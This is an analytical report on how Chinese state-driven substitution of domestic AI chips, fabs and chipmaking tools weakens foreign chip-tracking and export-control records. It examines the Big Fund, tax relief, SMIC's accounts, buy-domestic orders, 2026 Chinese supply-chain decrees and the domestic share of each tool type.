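# Reliability of compute governance under state-driven chip substitution

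## What do chip-tracking schemes track, and what is chip substitution?

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the chips and data centres that AI systems need ("compute" means computing power). Much of it consists of keeping records of who makes AI chips, who buys them, and who owns the factories. AI chips are processors built to train or run large AI models in data centres. A small number of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands hold most of these records, and their governments can order them to report or refuse a sale.

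China is trying to escape that arrangement. The state pays for domestic chips, chip factories (fabs) and chipmaking machines (tools) to replace foreign ones that it can no longer buy freely. This is usually called substitution. It also affects oversight, because a foreign supplier that loses a Chinese customer stops learning about that customer. How much the loss matters depends on which records the trackers were using.

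### Why governments track chips rather than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made what is still the standard case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to an AI system. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can share it at almost no cost. Their example is the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object, so nobody else can use its computing power while one firm is using it, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off.

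They attributed four properties to compute. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building whose power and cooling are easy to notice. It is excludable, because an owner can keep people away from a machine. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. And its supply chain is concentrated, with one or two dominant suppliers at several steps. They scored compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any, though these scores are judgements, not measurements.

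Detectability, excludability and quantifiability are properties of the hardware. A chip made in Shanghai draws power and takes up floor space just as one made in Taiwan does. Concentration describes the market at a particular time, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it could change and make compute harder to govern. They also point out that concentration strengthens the other properties, because chips are much easier to count when nearly all of them come from the same few factories. Substitution reduces concentration directly and so weakens the other three properties indirectly.

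Barnett (2026) reaches a similar view in *The Closing Window*, though he has a more demanding goal, which is for governments to keep the ability to halt AI development altogether. Tracking new chips is tractable because a handful of fabs produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and a more diffuse supply chain would make it substantially harder. He still considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already on the market, some of which were smuggled and left no formal records.

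### One AI chip, from design to data centre

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) uses Nvidia's H100 as its example. Nvidia lays out the circuit with specialised design software. It owns no fab, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry (a fab that makes chips to other firms' designs). There the chip starts as a patch of a blank silicon wafer. Deposition machines lay down a thin film, a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern on to a light-sensitive coating, and etchers cut away material where the pattern leaves it exposed. Other machines then clean and inspect the wafer, and the cycle repeats many times.

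A fab needs all of these tools, but the scanner is the hardest to get. The most advanced scanners use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, and it has never sold one to China. The best scanners Chinese fabs have been able to buy are immersion DUV machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and fabs guard this figure closely.

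The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. A packaging plant joins the two on a shared base. An H100 has one processor and five or six memory stacks, depending on the version. The packaged chip, about the size of a postage stamp, is mounted on a board the size of a long hardback book to make an accelerator. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro fit roughly four to eight accelerators into a server, together with an ordinary processor, networking, storage and cooling. A cloud company or other customer then installs the servers in a data centre.

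Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has gathered the leading market shares at each step:

| Step | Who leads | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | about 86% |
| Most advanced logic fabs | Taiwan (mainly TSMC) | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | all of it; the largest has about 57% |
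| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |
| EUV scanners | ASML | 100% |
| Fab tools of all kinds | five firms | 70% |
| Silicon wafers | five firms | 90% |

The 92% figure for Taiwan may be out of date, since Akimitsu cites a 2021 source for it. The figures are also global, so they do not describe the Chinese market, where US rules keep several of these firms from selling their best products.

Tracking is easier because several firms in this supply chain keep records that cover the same chip. TSMC counts wafers and packages, the memory makers count stacks, Nvidia counts boards, and the server makers count servers. Ten thousand H100s with six stacks each need sixty thousand stacks of memory, so if one firm understates its numbers, they should conflict with another firm's. This cross-check depends on the firms being independent, and is much less useful if the designer, the fab, the packager and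 the memory maker all answer to one government that would prefer to keep the total private.

Toolmakers are a step further up the supply chain. The largest are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. They know which fab received each machine, and often how heavily the fab uses it, because their engineers service it. Toolmakers also have their own suppliers, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics.

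### Export controls in brief

US export controls are the closest thing to a working chip-tracking law, although their purpose was to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A seller of a controlled good needs a BIS licence for certain destinations, buyers or uses. The BIS Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence.

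These rules also apply to some foreign companies, because the foreign direct product rule gives the United States a claim to jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. In October 2023, for instance, BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries. Foundries making chips for them then needed a BIS licence before shipping, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

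BIS claimed much broader jurisdiction in May 2025. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes guidance in which the agency presumes that advanced chips from Chinese companies, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, "likely" fall under US law. However, BIS can claim authority over every Ascend chip without knowing how many exist. The claim also weakens as Chinese firms remove US technology from their production lines, because it depends on their use of that technology.

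BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. On 7 October 2022 it barred the sale to China of AI chips above a set performance, restricted Chinese designers' access to foreign fabs, and cut off US tools, parts and design software. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on their own toolmakers in May and June 2023. In October 2023 BIS revised its test for chips, replacing the speed of links between chips with performance density (roughly, computing power for a given chip area). It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop re-routing and added more tools to the controls (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

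Export controls are an awkward basis for tracking chips, even where they apply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that they depend on the ability to confirm who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries. The controls don't provide either ability.

### Production, sales and ownership

Tracking how many AI chips each fab makes requires production records. The fab has the best records, followed by the packager and the memory makers. US law applies to these firms order by order. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set extra checks for fabs and packagers. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless the exporter can show otherwise. According to an April summary by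 BIS (2026), exporters could do so through approved designers, approved packagers, or designers who met set criteria.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), fabs and packagers anywhere in the world now need a licence to transfer certain AI chips if the designer has neither "approved" nor "authorized" status, and they have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. TSMC therefore has to vet its customers to know whose chips it is making, but the rule doesn't require it to count all the chips it makes. The rule also depends on fabs answering to BIS. SMIC, China's leading foundry, knows its own output but doesn't have to report it to any foreign government.

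Sales records are more widely spread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists the firms whose books inspectors would want:

- chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei
- younger chip firms such as Cerebras and Groq
- server makers: Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo
- the distributors in between

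Today, these firms have to give governments information mostly because of export licensing. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that recipients there with US headquarters don't need a licence but must report monthly. Exporters who supply foreign data centres must also obtain and keep records of how those data centres check their own customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

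Sales into China can also create a record. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips in January from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Its conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers and require the recipient to screen remote users. BIS learns from these license applications who wants the chips, but it receives no application when a Chinese cloud company buys domestic chips from Huawei.

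Trackers follow the ownership of fabs because many controls on tools depend on who the buyer is. They rely on company registers and stock-exchange filings, which for a Chinese fab are mostly Chinese. US law requires the exporter to check who owns the fab but does not require the fab to disclose its owners. The Entity List names parties but not their owners, and historically an unlisted, legally separate subsidiary could keep buying, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The Affiliates Rule would extend listing to foreign firms in which listed parties own 50% or more. BIS published the rule in September 2025, suspended it that November, and has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

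Systems that would combine these scattered duties exist only as proposals. Sastry and colleagues sketch an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include a registry and a chain of custody in their plan for a global "pause button" on AI training, and state that they do not assume the political will exists. The draft treaty would require everyone with a chip cluster above a set size to declare it, and would use several years of sales records to catch omissions. The most thorough proposal, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and would halt production at any fab that nobody can track. The United States required companies to report large computing clusters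 under an executive order of October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two of these proposals depend on a shared supply chain, which substitution removes. *How to Catch a GPU* treats tracking production as feasible because TSMC dominates advanced packaging and has no rival of similar scale or yield. The draft treaty offers some assurance against secret state projects on the ground that even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Both arguments are reasonable if everyone buys from the same suppliers, but a state with its own designer, fab, memory maker and packager could supply a secret programme without buying anything from abroad.

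### Chips, tools and tool parts

Substitution can mean replacing foreign chips, foreign chipmaking tools, or foreign parts in chipmaking tools. Each kind removes a different foreign firm from those that could report.

At the chip level, substitution means that a Chinese data centre buys Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's, so Nvidia and its distributors have nothing to report. TSMC has nothing to report either if a Chinese fab makes the replacement. Grunewald and Phenicie note that Huawei's Ascend 910 and the BR100 from Biren, another Chinese designer, both relied on foreign foundries until US controls cut off access. Memory also matters at this level, because if a domestic processor still uses Korean HBM, a company in Korea still has a count of the stacks.

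A fab that makes domestic chips may still use foreign tools. Huawei's 2023 smartphone processor, for example, came from a Chinese fab that used foreign tools and a fairly advanced, 7-nanometre-class process. Foreign toolmakers cannot tell how many chips such a fab ships, but they know what machines it has, so they can estimate its maximum output. They can no longer do so once the fab replaces those machines with ones from Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC.

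A Chinese toolmaker may in turn depend on foreign pumps, valves, lasers or lenses. The firm that sells the pumps knows how many the toolmaker ordered, but probably doesn't know which fab will get the finished machine. Still, the toolmaker can't build more tools than it has parts for. Once domestic parts replace the foreign ones, and if the fab's wafers and chemicals are domestic too, no foreign firm has a commercial record of any step. Outsiders then have only what the state publishes, what they can observe from a distance, and what inspectors are allowed to see.

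Substitution need not proceed through the levels in order, and it happens gradually at each one. A fab could replace its foreign etchers years before its foreign scanners. Tracking therefore depends on which foreign suppliers' records are still available, and these are less informative the further the supplier is up the supply chain from the finished chip. Nvidia's records would show how many chips each customer bought, while ASML's give an upper limit on what one fab can make. A pump maker's records give only an upper limit on how many machines of a certain kind exist somewhere in China.

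### Coverage, error and delay

Whether substitution makes a tracking scheme less reliable depends on how it affects coverage, error and delay. Coverage is the share of a country's AI computing power that the scheme can account for. Error is the gap between outsiders' estimate of the country's total computing power and the true total, as a percentage of the true total. Delay is how long outsiders take to notice a change.

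Suppose a country has computing power equal to one million H100s, with 900,000 from foreign chips and 100,000 from domestic ones. Trackers have perfect sales records for the foreign chips and no other data, so coverage is 90%. Over the next year, the country adds the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in foreign chips and 500,000 in domestic ones. Coverage falls to 62.5% (1.0 million out of 1.6 million), even though the sales records are still perfect and nobody smuggled chips or lied about them.

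Analysts then estimate from outside that there are between 300,000 and 900,000 domestic chips, when there are actually 600,000. They could be off by as much as 300,000 chips, which is half the domestic number and about 19% of the total. If their first estimate appears nine months after the chips went into service, they would have believed throughout that delay that coverage was still about 90%.

Barnett warns that even where most hardware is easy to track, a large enough absolute number of untracked chips may defeat a restraint regime. He says a frontier training run needs 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Tracking 95% of the chips in a country with two million leaves 100,000 untracked, enough for such a run, while tracking 50% in a country with five thousand leaves 2,500, too few for one. How reliable tracking must be therefore depends on its use. A treaty that bans large training runs needs the number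 of untracked chips to be small in absolute terms. A government that only wants to know whether China's total is growing faster than its own could tolerate a 20% error if it received the estimate within months.

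## How does the Chinese state drive substitution, and what does it disclose?

The Chinese state pays for much of the effort to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. It invests in chip companies, cuts their taxes, and tells fabs and data centres to buy domestic products. These measures create records, and the public ones are useful to chip trackers because no foreign company has a sales record for a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and a Chinese cloud firm buys. But the public records mostly list company names and sums of money, and trackers need to know how many AI chips a factory makes.

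### The Big Fund

The best-known source of money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. It began in September 2014 and raised about $22 billion in its first round. Its main owners are the finance ministry (37%), the state-owned China Development Bank (22%) and the state tobacco monopoly (11%). The government added a second phase of about $29 billion in 2019. A third phase followed in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about a third of it from six state-owned banks.

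Chinese securities firms estimated that at least 60% of the fund's first phase and 75% of its second went into chip manufacturing. The third phase focuses more on chipmaking tools, and analysts also expected it to fund HBM. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn* reports that one investment of 2 billion yuan pays for research on core parts for etchers and lithography systems. The fund is therefore paying to replace foreign chips, tools and tool parts at the same time.

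The fund usually buys minority stakes, which are fairly well documented in public records. Listed companies name their large shareholders in their filings, and unlisted ones appear in China's company register. Reuters used registration records in 2023 to show that the fund had put 14.56 billion yuan into Changxin Xinqiao, a memory-chip company, for a stake of about 33%. Such records show who got the money, when, and roughly what the company makes, but not how many machines the money bought or whether they were for ordinary memory or HBM.

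The fund is secretive and has no website. Some of its money passes through other investment funds, which makes the final recipient harder to identify. The headline totals are also hard to use, since registered capital is what shareholders have promised to pay in, and the third phase runs until 2039. Its 344 billion yuan would come to about 23 billion a year if spread evenly, but nobody outside the fund knows whether it will spend the money that way.

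### Why announced money is a poor measure of capacity

Local governments also put in their own money, through city investment companies, cheap land and loans. This support is harder to add up because many separate bodies provide it, and some of it has gone to factories that never produced chips.

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) is the best-known case. It began in late 2017 with backing from the Wuhan government, a planned investment of 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion), and a promise to make chips at 14 nanometres, then 7 (smaller numbers mean newer process generations). In November 2019 a local court suspended the company's right to use its land over a dispute with a contractor. HSMC obtained an ASML immersion scanner, held a ceremony to welcome it, and soon afterwards pledged it to a bank as collateral for a loan.

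A local government report in July 2020 put HSMC's funding shortfall at 112.3 billion yuan, meaning the company had secured only about 12% of the planned sum. The district government took over the company that November, and HSMC dismissed all its staff in early 2021. It was one of six multibillion-dollar Chinese chip projects that failed between 2019 and 2021.

Announced budgets could overstate chipmaking capacity in one city and understate it in another. An analyst who estimated wafer capacity from HSMC's announced budget in 2018 would have credited China with a large advanced fab that never existed. Most projects don't fail so completely, however, and a government that wanted to hide a fab wouldn't announce its budget at all. Analysts therefore can't correct these errors by discounting every announcement by the same fraction.

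Still, outsiders learned a good deal about HSMC from a court, a district government and a foreign toolmaker's delivery. Local officials had a reason to publish the shortfall, because they needed someone to fill it. They would have less reason to publish anything about a successful fab that makes chips for a sanctioned company. The funders do not always have good information either. In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption body investigated the Big Fund and several of its executives, and the fund stopped investing for a few months.

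### Does a tax break make a fab disclose its process?

China ties its most generous tax relief to how advanced a fab is. Under rules that the finance ministry and three other agencies issued in 2020, the standard 25% corporate income tax falls as follows:

| Process used in the fab | Minimum operating period | Relief from income tax |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres or finer | 15 years | full exemption for 10 years |
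| 65 nanometres or finer | 15 years | full exemption for 5 years, then half rate for 5 |
| 130 nanometres or finer | 10 years | full exemption for 2 years, then half rate for 3 |

Under this rule, a company has to tell the Chinese government its process generation to get the money, which is information a chip tracker would want. The company applies to the planning and industry ministries, which draw up the list of eligible companies and projects with the finance ministry and the tax authority. Applicants can check their own status online, but the government doesn't publish the full list with each fab's process.

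Even the full list would be of limited use, because the top tier covers every process at 28 nanometres or below. A fab making 28-nanometre chips for cars gets the same exemption as a 7-nanometre fab making Huawei's Ascend processors. Knowing that a fab had a ten-year exemption would rule out a plant that uses only older processes, but little else.

The timing of the tax exemption also limits what it discloses. When the exemption applies to a whole company, it starts in the company's first profitable year. New fabs often lose money for years while they write off the cost of their machines, so the exemption may not affect the tax bill until long after production begins. A fab can also choose not to claim it. If the state wanted to keep a plant off the list, it could give the owner the same amount as capital.

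Other tax measures are broader. For 2023 to 2027, chip companies may deduct 220% of their research spending from taxable profit. For a company taxed at 25%, each 100 yuan of research therefore saves 30 yuan more in tax than the ordinary deduction would. Chip companies can also claim 15% on top of the value-added tax they paid on purchases. Both measures leave figures in company accounts, but they cover designers, packagers and toolmakers as well as fabs, and neither depends on the manufacturing process.

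Import relief is more informative. Until the end of 2030, makers of logic and memory chips at 65 nanometres or finer can import certain materials and tool parts duty-free if Chinese suppliers can't provide them. Major projects can also spread the value-added tax on imported machines over six years. Officials therefore have to maintain a list of what China still can't make, and customs in two countries record every import. Both the relief and the customs records stop when a domestic supplier takes over.

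### Reading SMIC's accounts

Outsiders can learn some things about SMIC from its company accounts. It is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai and publishes detailed results, but it left the New York Stock Exchange in 2019 and so no longer reports to the US securities regulator.

For 2024, SMIC reported revenue of about $8.0 billion and capital spending of about $7.3 billion. Few chipmakers could spend more than 90% of their revenue on buildings and machines for long without patient shareholders or public money, so the ratio is a sign of state support. SMIC reports its subsidies as government funding under other operating income, but only as a group-wide total that combines research grants for an advanced process with support for a plant making display chips. Accounting rules also let a company spread a grant for machines over the machines' working life, so the income recorded in any year can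 differ greatly from the cash received.

The tax note is more specific. In the past, SMIC has listed the tax holiday of each main subsidiary, so readers can match some plants to the tiers in the table above.

The state's minority stakes also lead to some disclosure. In 2020 state chip funds put more than $2 billion into the subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced lines. International accounting rules require a parent to publish summary figures for a subsidiary in which outside shareholders have a large interest, so readers should be able to follow that subsidiary's assets and revenue separately. The rule no longer applies once the parent owns the whole subsidiary. In 2025 SMIC announced that it would buy out the Big Fund and four other shareholders in a different manufacturing subsidiary, in Beijing.

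SMIC's accounts don't disclose its AI chip capacity. The company used to break down revenue by process generation, grouping 28 nanometres and everything finer together, but in 2022 it switched to a breakdown by wafer size. It still publishes total capacity, which rose during 2024 from about 806,000 to 948,000 eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month.

Suppose one advanced line makes 20,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. A twelve-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an eight-inch one, so the line counts as 45,000 eight-inch wafers, or just under 5% of SMIC's total. Doubling the line would add another 45,000, less than a third of the growth SMIC reported for 2024. A reader who saw only the total couldn't tell that doubling from an expansion of older plants. The number of working AI chips would be even harder to derive, because it also depends on yield and on how many of the line's wafers carry phone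 processors instead.

SMIC's accounts show that the company is expanding quickly with state help, and they rule out some wild guesses about its size. But an estimate of its AI chip output could be wrong by a factor of two and still be consistent with the accounts. Unlisted chipmakers publish far less, so their output is even harder to estimate.

### Orders to buy domestic tools and chips

The Chinese government also tells companies what to buy, and it has been much less open about this than about its tax rules. Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) carries a Reuters report on one unpublished requirement. Three people told Reuters that officials have instructed chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand a fab to prove, through procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. Officials typically reject applications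 that fall short, although they allow some flexibility when supply is tight. One source said the eventual aim is 100%.

Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* describes the 50% figure as an informal target and reports that the third Wuhan fab of the memory maker YMTC has already passed it. YMTC is now aiming for 70%, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026). That target is far above the average for Chinese fabs, where domestic machines made up about 35% of installed tools in 2025, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). The industry ministry also refunds up to 15% of what a fab spends on domestic tools, VietNamNet reports.

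The requirement also affects tools that export controls do not block. According to Daily Sabah, fabs are choosing Chinese suppliers even where American, Japanese, South Korean or European machines are still available. Foreign toolmakers are therefore losing customers that export controls still allowed them to serve, along with their knowledge of those customers.

A new fab's compliance with the quota is little help in assessing AI chip production. AI chips are made on advanced lines, and officials relax the requirement for those lines because Chinese suppliers can't yet provide everything they need. It is also unclear whether "half" means half the machines or half the spending. One immersion scanner costs as much as a dozen or more cleaning machines, so a fab could buy half its machines from Chinese suppliers and still spend most of its budget abroad.

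Tenders are a better source and can correct exaggerated claims, but only for buyers that have to publish them. Procurement data show that state-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth around 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000, and the whole sum would buy only one or two of ASML's immersion scanners. Most of the orders were presumably for parts or much simpler machines, so the record does not show a breakthrough.

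In November 2025 Reuters reported similar guidance on the chips themselves, requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Regulators told such projects to remove foreign chips or cancel planned purchases if they were less than 30% complete. They would decide on more advanced projects case by case, according to China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*. The reports rest on two unnamed sources.

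For someone tracking chips, this guidance could make old records wrong as well as leave gaps in new ones. If a state-funded data centre had to remove 5,000 Nvidia chips it had already installed, Nvidia's records would still show a sale to that site, even though the chips might have gone to a private Chinese company. Officials decide on later-stage projects one by one and in private, so outsiders can't work out which sites' records need correcting.

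### What the United States asks for in return for its subsidies

Governments can require companies to disclose more in return for subsidies. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise domestic chip factories, and applicants had to give the Commerce Department financial models covering expected wafer output, yields and prices. The department pays grants in stages as a company reaches agreed construction and production milestones, so recipients have to keep proving what they have built. Recipients also accept a ten-year limit on expanding chip production in China and a few other countries, must notify the department of planned expansions there, and risk having to repay the money.

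The US government learns far more about the fabs it subsidises than the public does. Award announcements usually give the site, the amount and the process generation, but yields and prices stay confidential. Chinese analysts can learn more about a subsidised fab in Arizona than US analysts can about an advanced fab in Shanghai, but neither group gets the figures needed to estimate how many chips a fab makes.

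The form of state support also affects what a government learns. In August 2025 the US government turned Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel announced that the stake came without a board seat or any special right to information, and that the government had dropped its claims to recover or share in the money it had already paid. A government can evidently know less as a shareholder than as a grant-giver, so the Big Fund's stakes may not automatically give Beijing good production data, though Beijing has other ways to get them. Negotiators of any future agreement on AI chips would probably have to ask the Chinese government for records it already collects for its own purposes, because foreign companies won't have them.

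### China's rules on gathering information and obeying foreign law

In 2026 China gave itself more power to collect supply-chain information and made it riskier for others to do so. The main text is State Council Decree 834, on the security of industrial and supply chains, which Premier Li Qiang signed on 31 March. Under the decree, as translated in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, ministries are to list critical sectors, promote information sharing within them, and monitor the supply of materials, technology and equipment. The government had not published the list when the decree appeared, so it was unclear whether chips were on it, but People's Daily Online's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* presents the decree partly as a response to US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

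Article 13 matters most for chip tracking, but lawyers disagree about how much it prohibits. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, describes it as an explicit ban on unauthorised investigations or information-gathering about supply chains within China. In the firm's own translation, however, the article provides for action only against people who gather such information in violation of existing Chinese laws and rules. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* supports this narrower reading. It treats the article as a cross-reference to existing data and security law, so ordinary audits and supplier checks that were already legal remain so.

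The narrower reading fits the text better, but it may not reassure people who do this work. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* also lists violations of "relevant state provisions", a vague phrase that could cover rules outsiders have never seen. It includes a Justice Ministry explanation that simply calls unauthorised collection prohibited. Zhong Lun notes that China had already imposed countermeasures in 2023 on a US data-intelligence firm that it accused of collecting sensitive information about Xinjiang and supporting US sanctions. Whichever reading is correct, a researcher who interviews fab suppliers in Shanghai has good reason to worry. Article 13 covers activity within China, so someone studying satellite images in London has much less to fear from it.

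Decree 834 also allows the government to investigate foreign companies that "interrupt normal transactions" with Chinese ones and harm China's supply-chain security. Investigators may question the company and copy its documents, and the government may then ban it from trading with or investing in China. The Commerce Ministry issued 22 articles of detailed rules in June, according to Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026). The ministry can open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, as Mondaq's *China’s Mechanism For Industrial And Supply Chain Resilience And Security* explains, so a Chinese fab that loses its supply of foreign parts could ask its government to investigate the supplier.

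Decree 835, also from April 2026, targets obedience to foreign law more directly. It builds on counter-sanctions rules that China has been adding since 2020, and authorises the Justice Ministry to identify "improper" foreign measures and forbid people to carry them out, according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire*. Penalties for defying such an order include fines, trade restrictions, blocks on sending data abroad and criminal liability, according to Conventus Law. Foreign organisations that merely promote an improper measure can end up on a "malicious entity list".

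China first used Decree 835 against a European Commission investigation into subsidies, on which the Justice Ministry issued a formal determination on 15 May 2026, Linklaters reports. The investigation targeted Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and China urged people and organisations not to cooperate, according to Daily Sabah's *US issues new advisory, saying China 'riskier' for American firms*. China invoked the decree against EU investigations again in August, according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026). Nuctech doesn't make AI chips, but China could use the same power to block a foreign government from asking SMIC's suppliers or investors how much state support a fab had received.

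It could also disrupt checks that US export rules now require, such as Chinese buyers of certain Nvidia chips screening their remote users. There are no reports that the Justice Ministry has objected to this screening, and Chinese companies that want the chips have a reason to comply. If it did object, a buyer would have to give up the chips or disobey the order. A foreign toolmaker could face a similar conflict if its government told it to stop servicing Chinese fabs, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes for ASML.

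On 30 November 2026 three US agencies warned American companies about six of these decrees. According to Tulsa Today, the warning also covers limits on transferring technology and commercial data abroad (Decree 837) and exit bans for Chinese citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules (Decree 841). Decree 842 could help substitution directly, because it creates ways to challenge foreign rights in chip designs and to license them without the owner's consent. The US government is a party to the dispute and issued its warning days after announcing new tariffs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the assessment the day after the warning.

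Enforcement has been selective so far, but a few cases may be enough to deter other firms. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* reports that in August the Commerce Ministry put seven US entities, including technology companies and a non-governmental organisation, on its countermeasures list and barred anyone in China from dealing with them. A consultancy or parts supplier with staff in China could decide that counting fab tools for a foreign client is too risky, even if it has never lost a court case.

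## How far do Chinese chip factories still depend on foreign tools?

Chinese fabs still buy most of their tools abroad, and no Chinese company has shown that its scanners can replace the ones that print AI chips. People who track chips can therefore still use foreign sales records, but state money and purchasing orders have reduced dependence on foreign tools much faster for some machines than for others.

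### Domestic share by tool type

The French market research firm Yole Group, in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, puts Chinese suppliers' share of the country's tool market at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and projects 39% for 2030. The broker Bernstein puts the share at under a tenth in 2021 and over a quarter in 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in December 2026.

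The China Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, gives a higher figure of 35% for 2025, up from 25% in 2024 and above a target of 30%, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The figure more likely covers the year's purchases, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes it, than all installed tools, as some accounts say. Fabs keep their tools for many years, so the installed share should move slowly. If half of all new tools had been Chinese, the total stock would have had to grow by two-thirds in one year to lift the installed share from 25% to 35%.

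The table breaks these figures down by type of tool. The last column instead shows Chinese companies' share of worldwide sales, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Tool type | Yole Group: share in China, 2025 | Tom's Hardware: share in China, 2025 | CSET: share of world sales, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | under 5% | 18% | 4% of the simplest type (i-line) |
| Etching | over 30% | over 40% | 11% (dry etching) |
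| Deposition | over 30% | over 40% | 7% |
| Polishing | over 30% | no figure | almost 11% (2023) |
| Inspection and measurement | about 12% | 25% | no figure |
| Ion implantation | about 12% | no figure | no figure |

Polishing machines flatten the wafer between layers. Ion implanters shoot charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The figures in the second column come from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*. Tom's Hardware takes its overall figure from the trade association, but it is unclear whether its 18% for lithography and 25% for inspection also come from there.

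Yole values the whole Chinese market at $46.7 billion in 2025, so the gap between 23.2% and 35% is worth about $5.5 billion. The association may be counting machines, while Yole measures spending. Counting machines would raise the domestic share because imported scanners are expensive. The association also has a reason to report that its industry beat a target.

CSET's figures offer a rough check. China bought around 40% of the world's chip tools in 2024. If Chinese toolmakers sold almost everything at home, their 11% share of world sales in dry etching would be about 27% of the Chinese market, and their 7% share in deposition would be about 18%. Both results are closer to Yole's, though they are a year older than the other figures. CSET's data come largely from companies' own revenue reports and leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, so they could miss some of what Huawei's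 partners make.

For someone tracking AI chips, Chinese toolmakers' overall share matters less than their share in lithography, where it is lowest. A production line with Chinese etchers and polishers still needs scanners, and ASML still has a record of its scanner sales. Yole and Tom's Hardware agree that Chinese lithography machines mostly serve packaging plants or older processes, so neither the 5% nor the 18% figure means that Chinese scanners are printing AI processors.

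The shares also cover all fabs, including the many that make simple chips for cars and appliances. Yole finds that Chinese toolmakers have gained most in the older processes used for such chips. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips, CSET puts their share of world sales at less than 1%. Some Chinese tools are designed for advanced chips, though. For example, TrendForce reports that TSMC has been validating an AMEC etcher for 5-nanometre processes.

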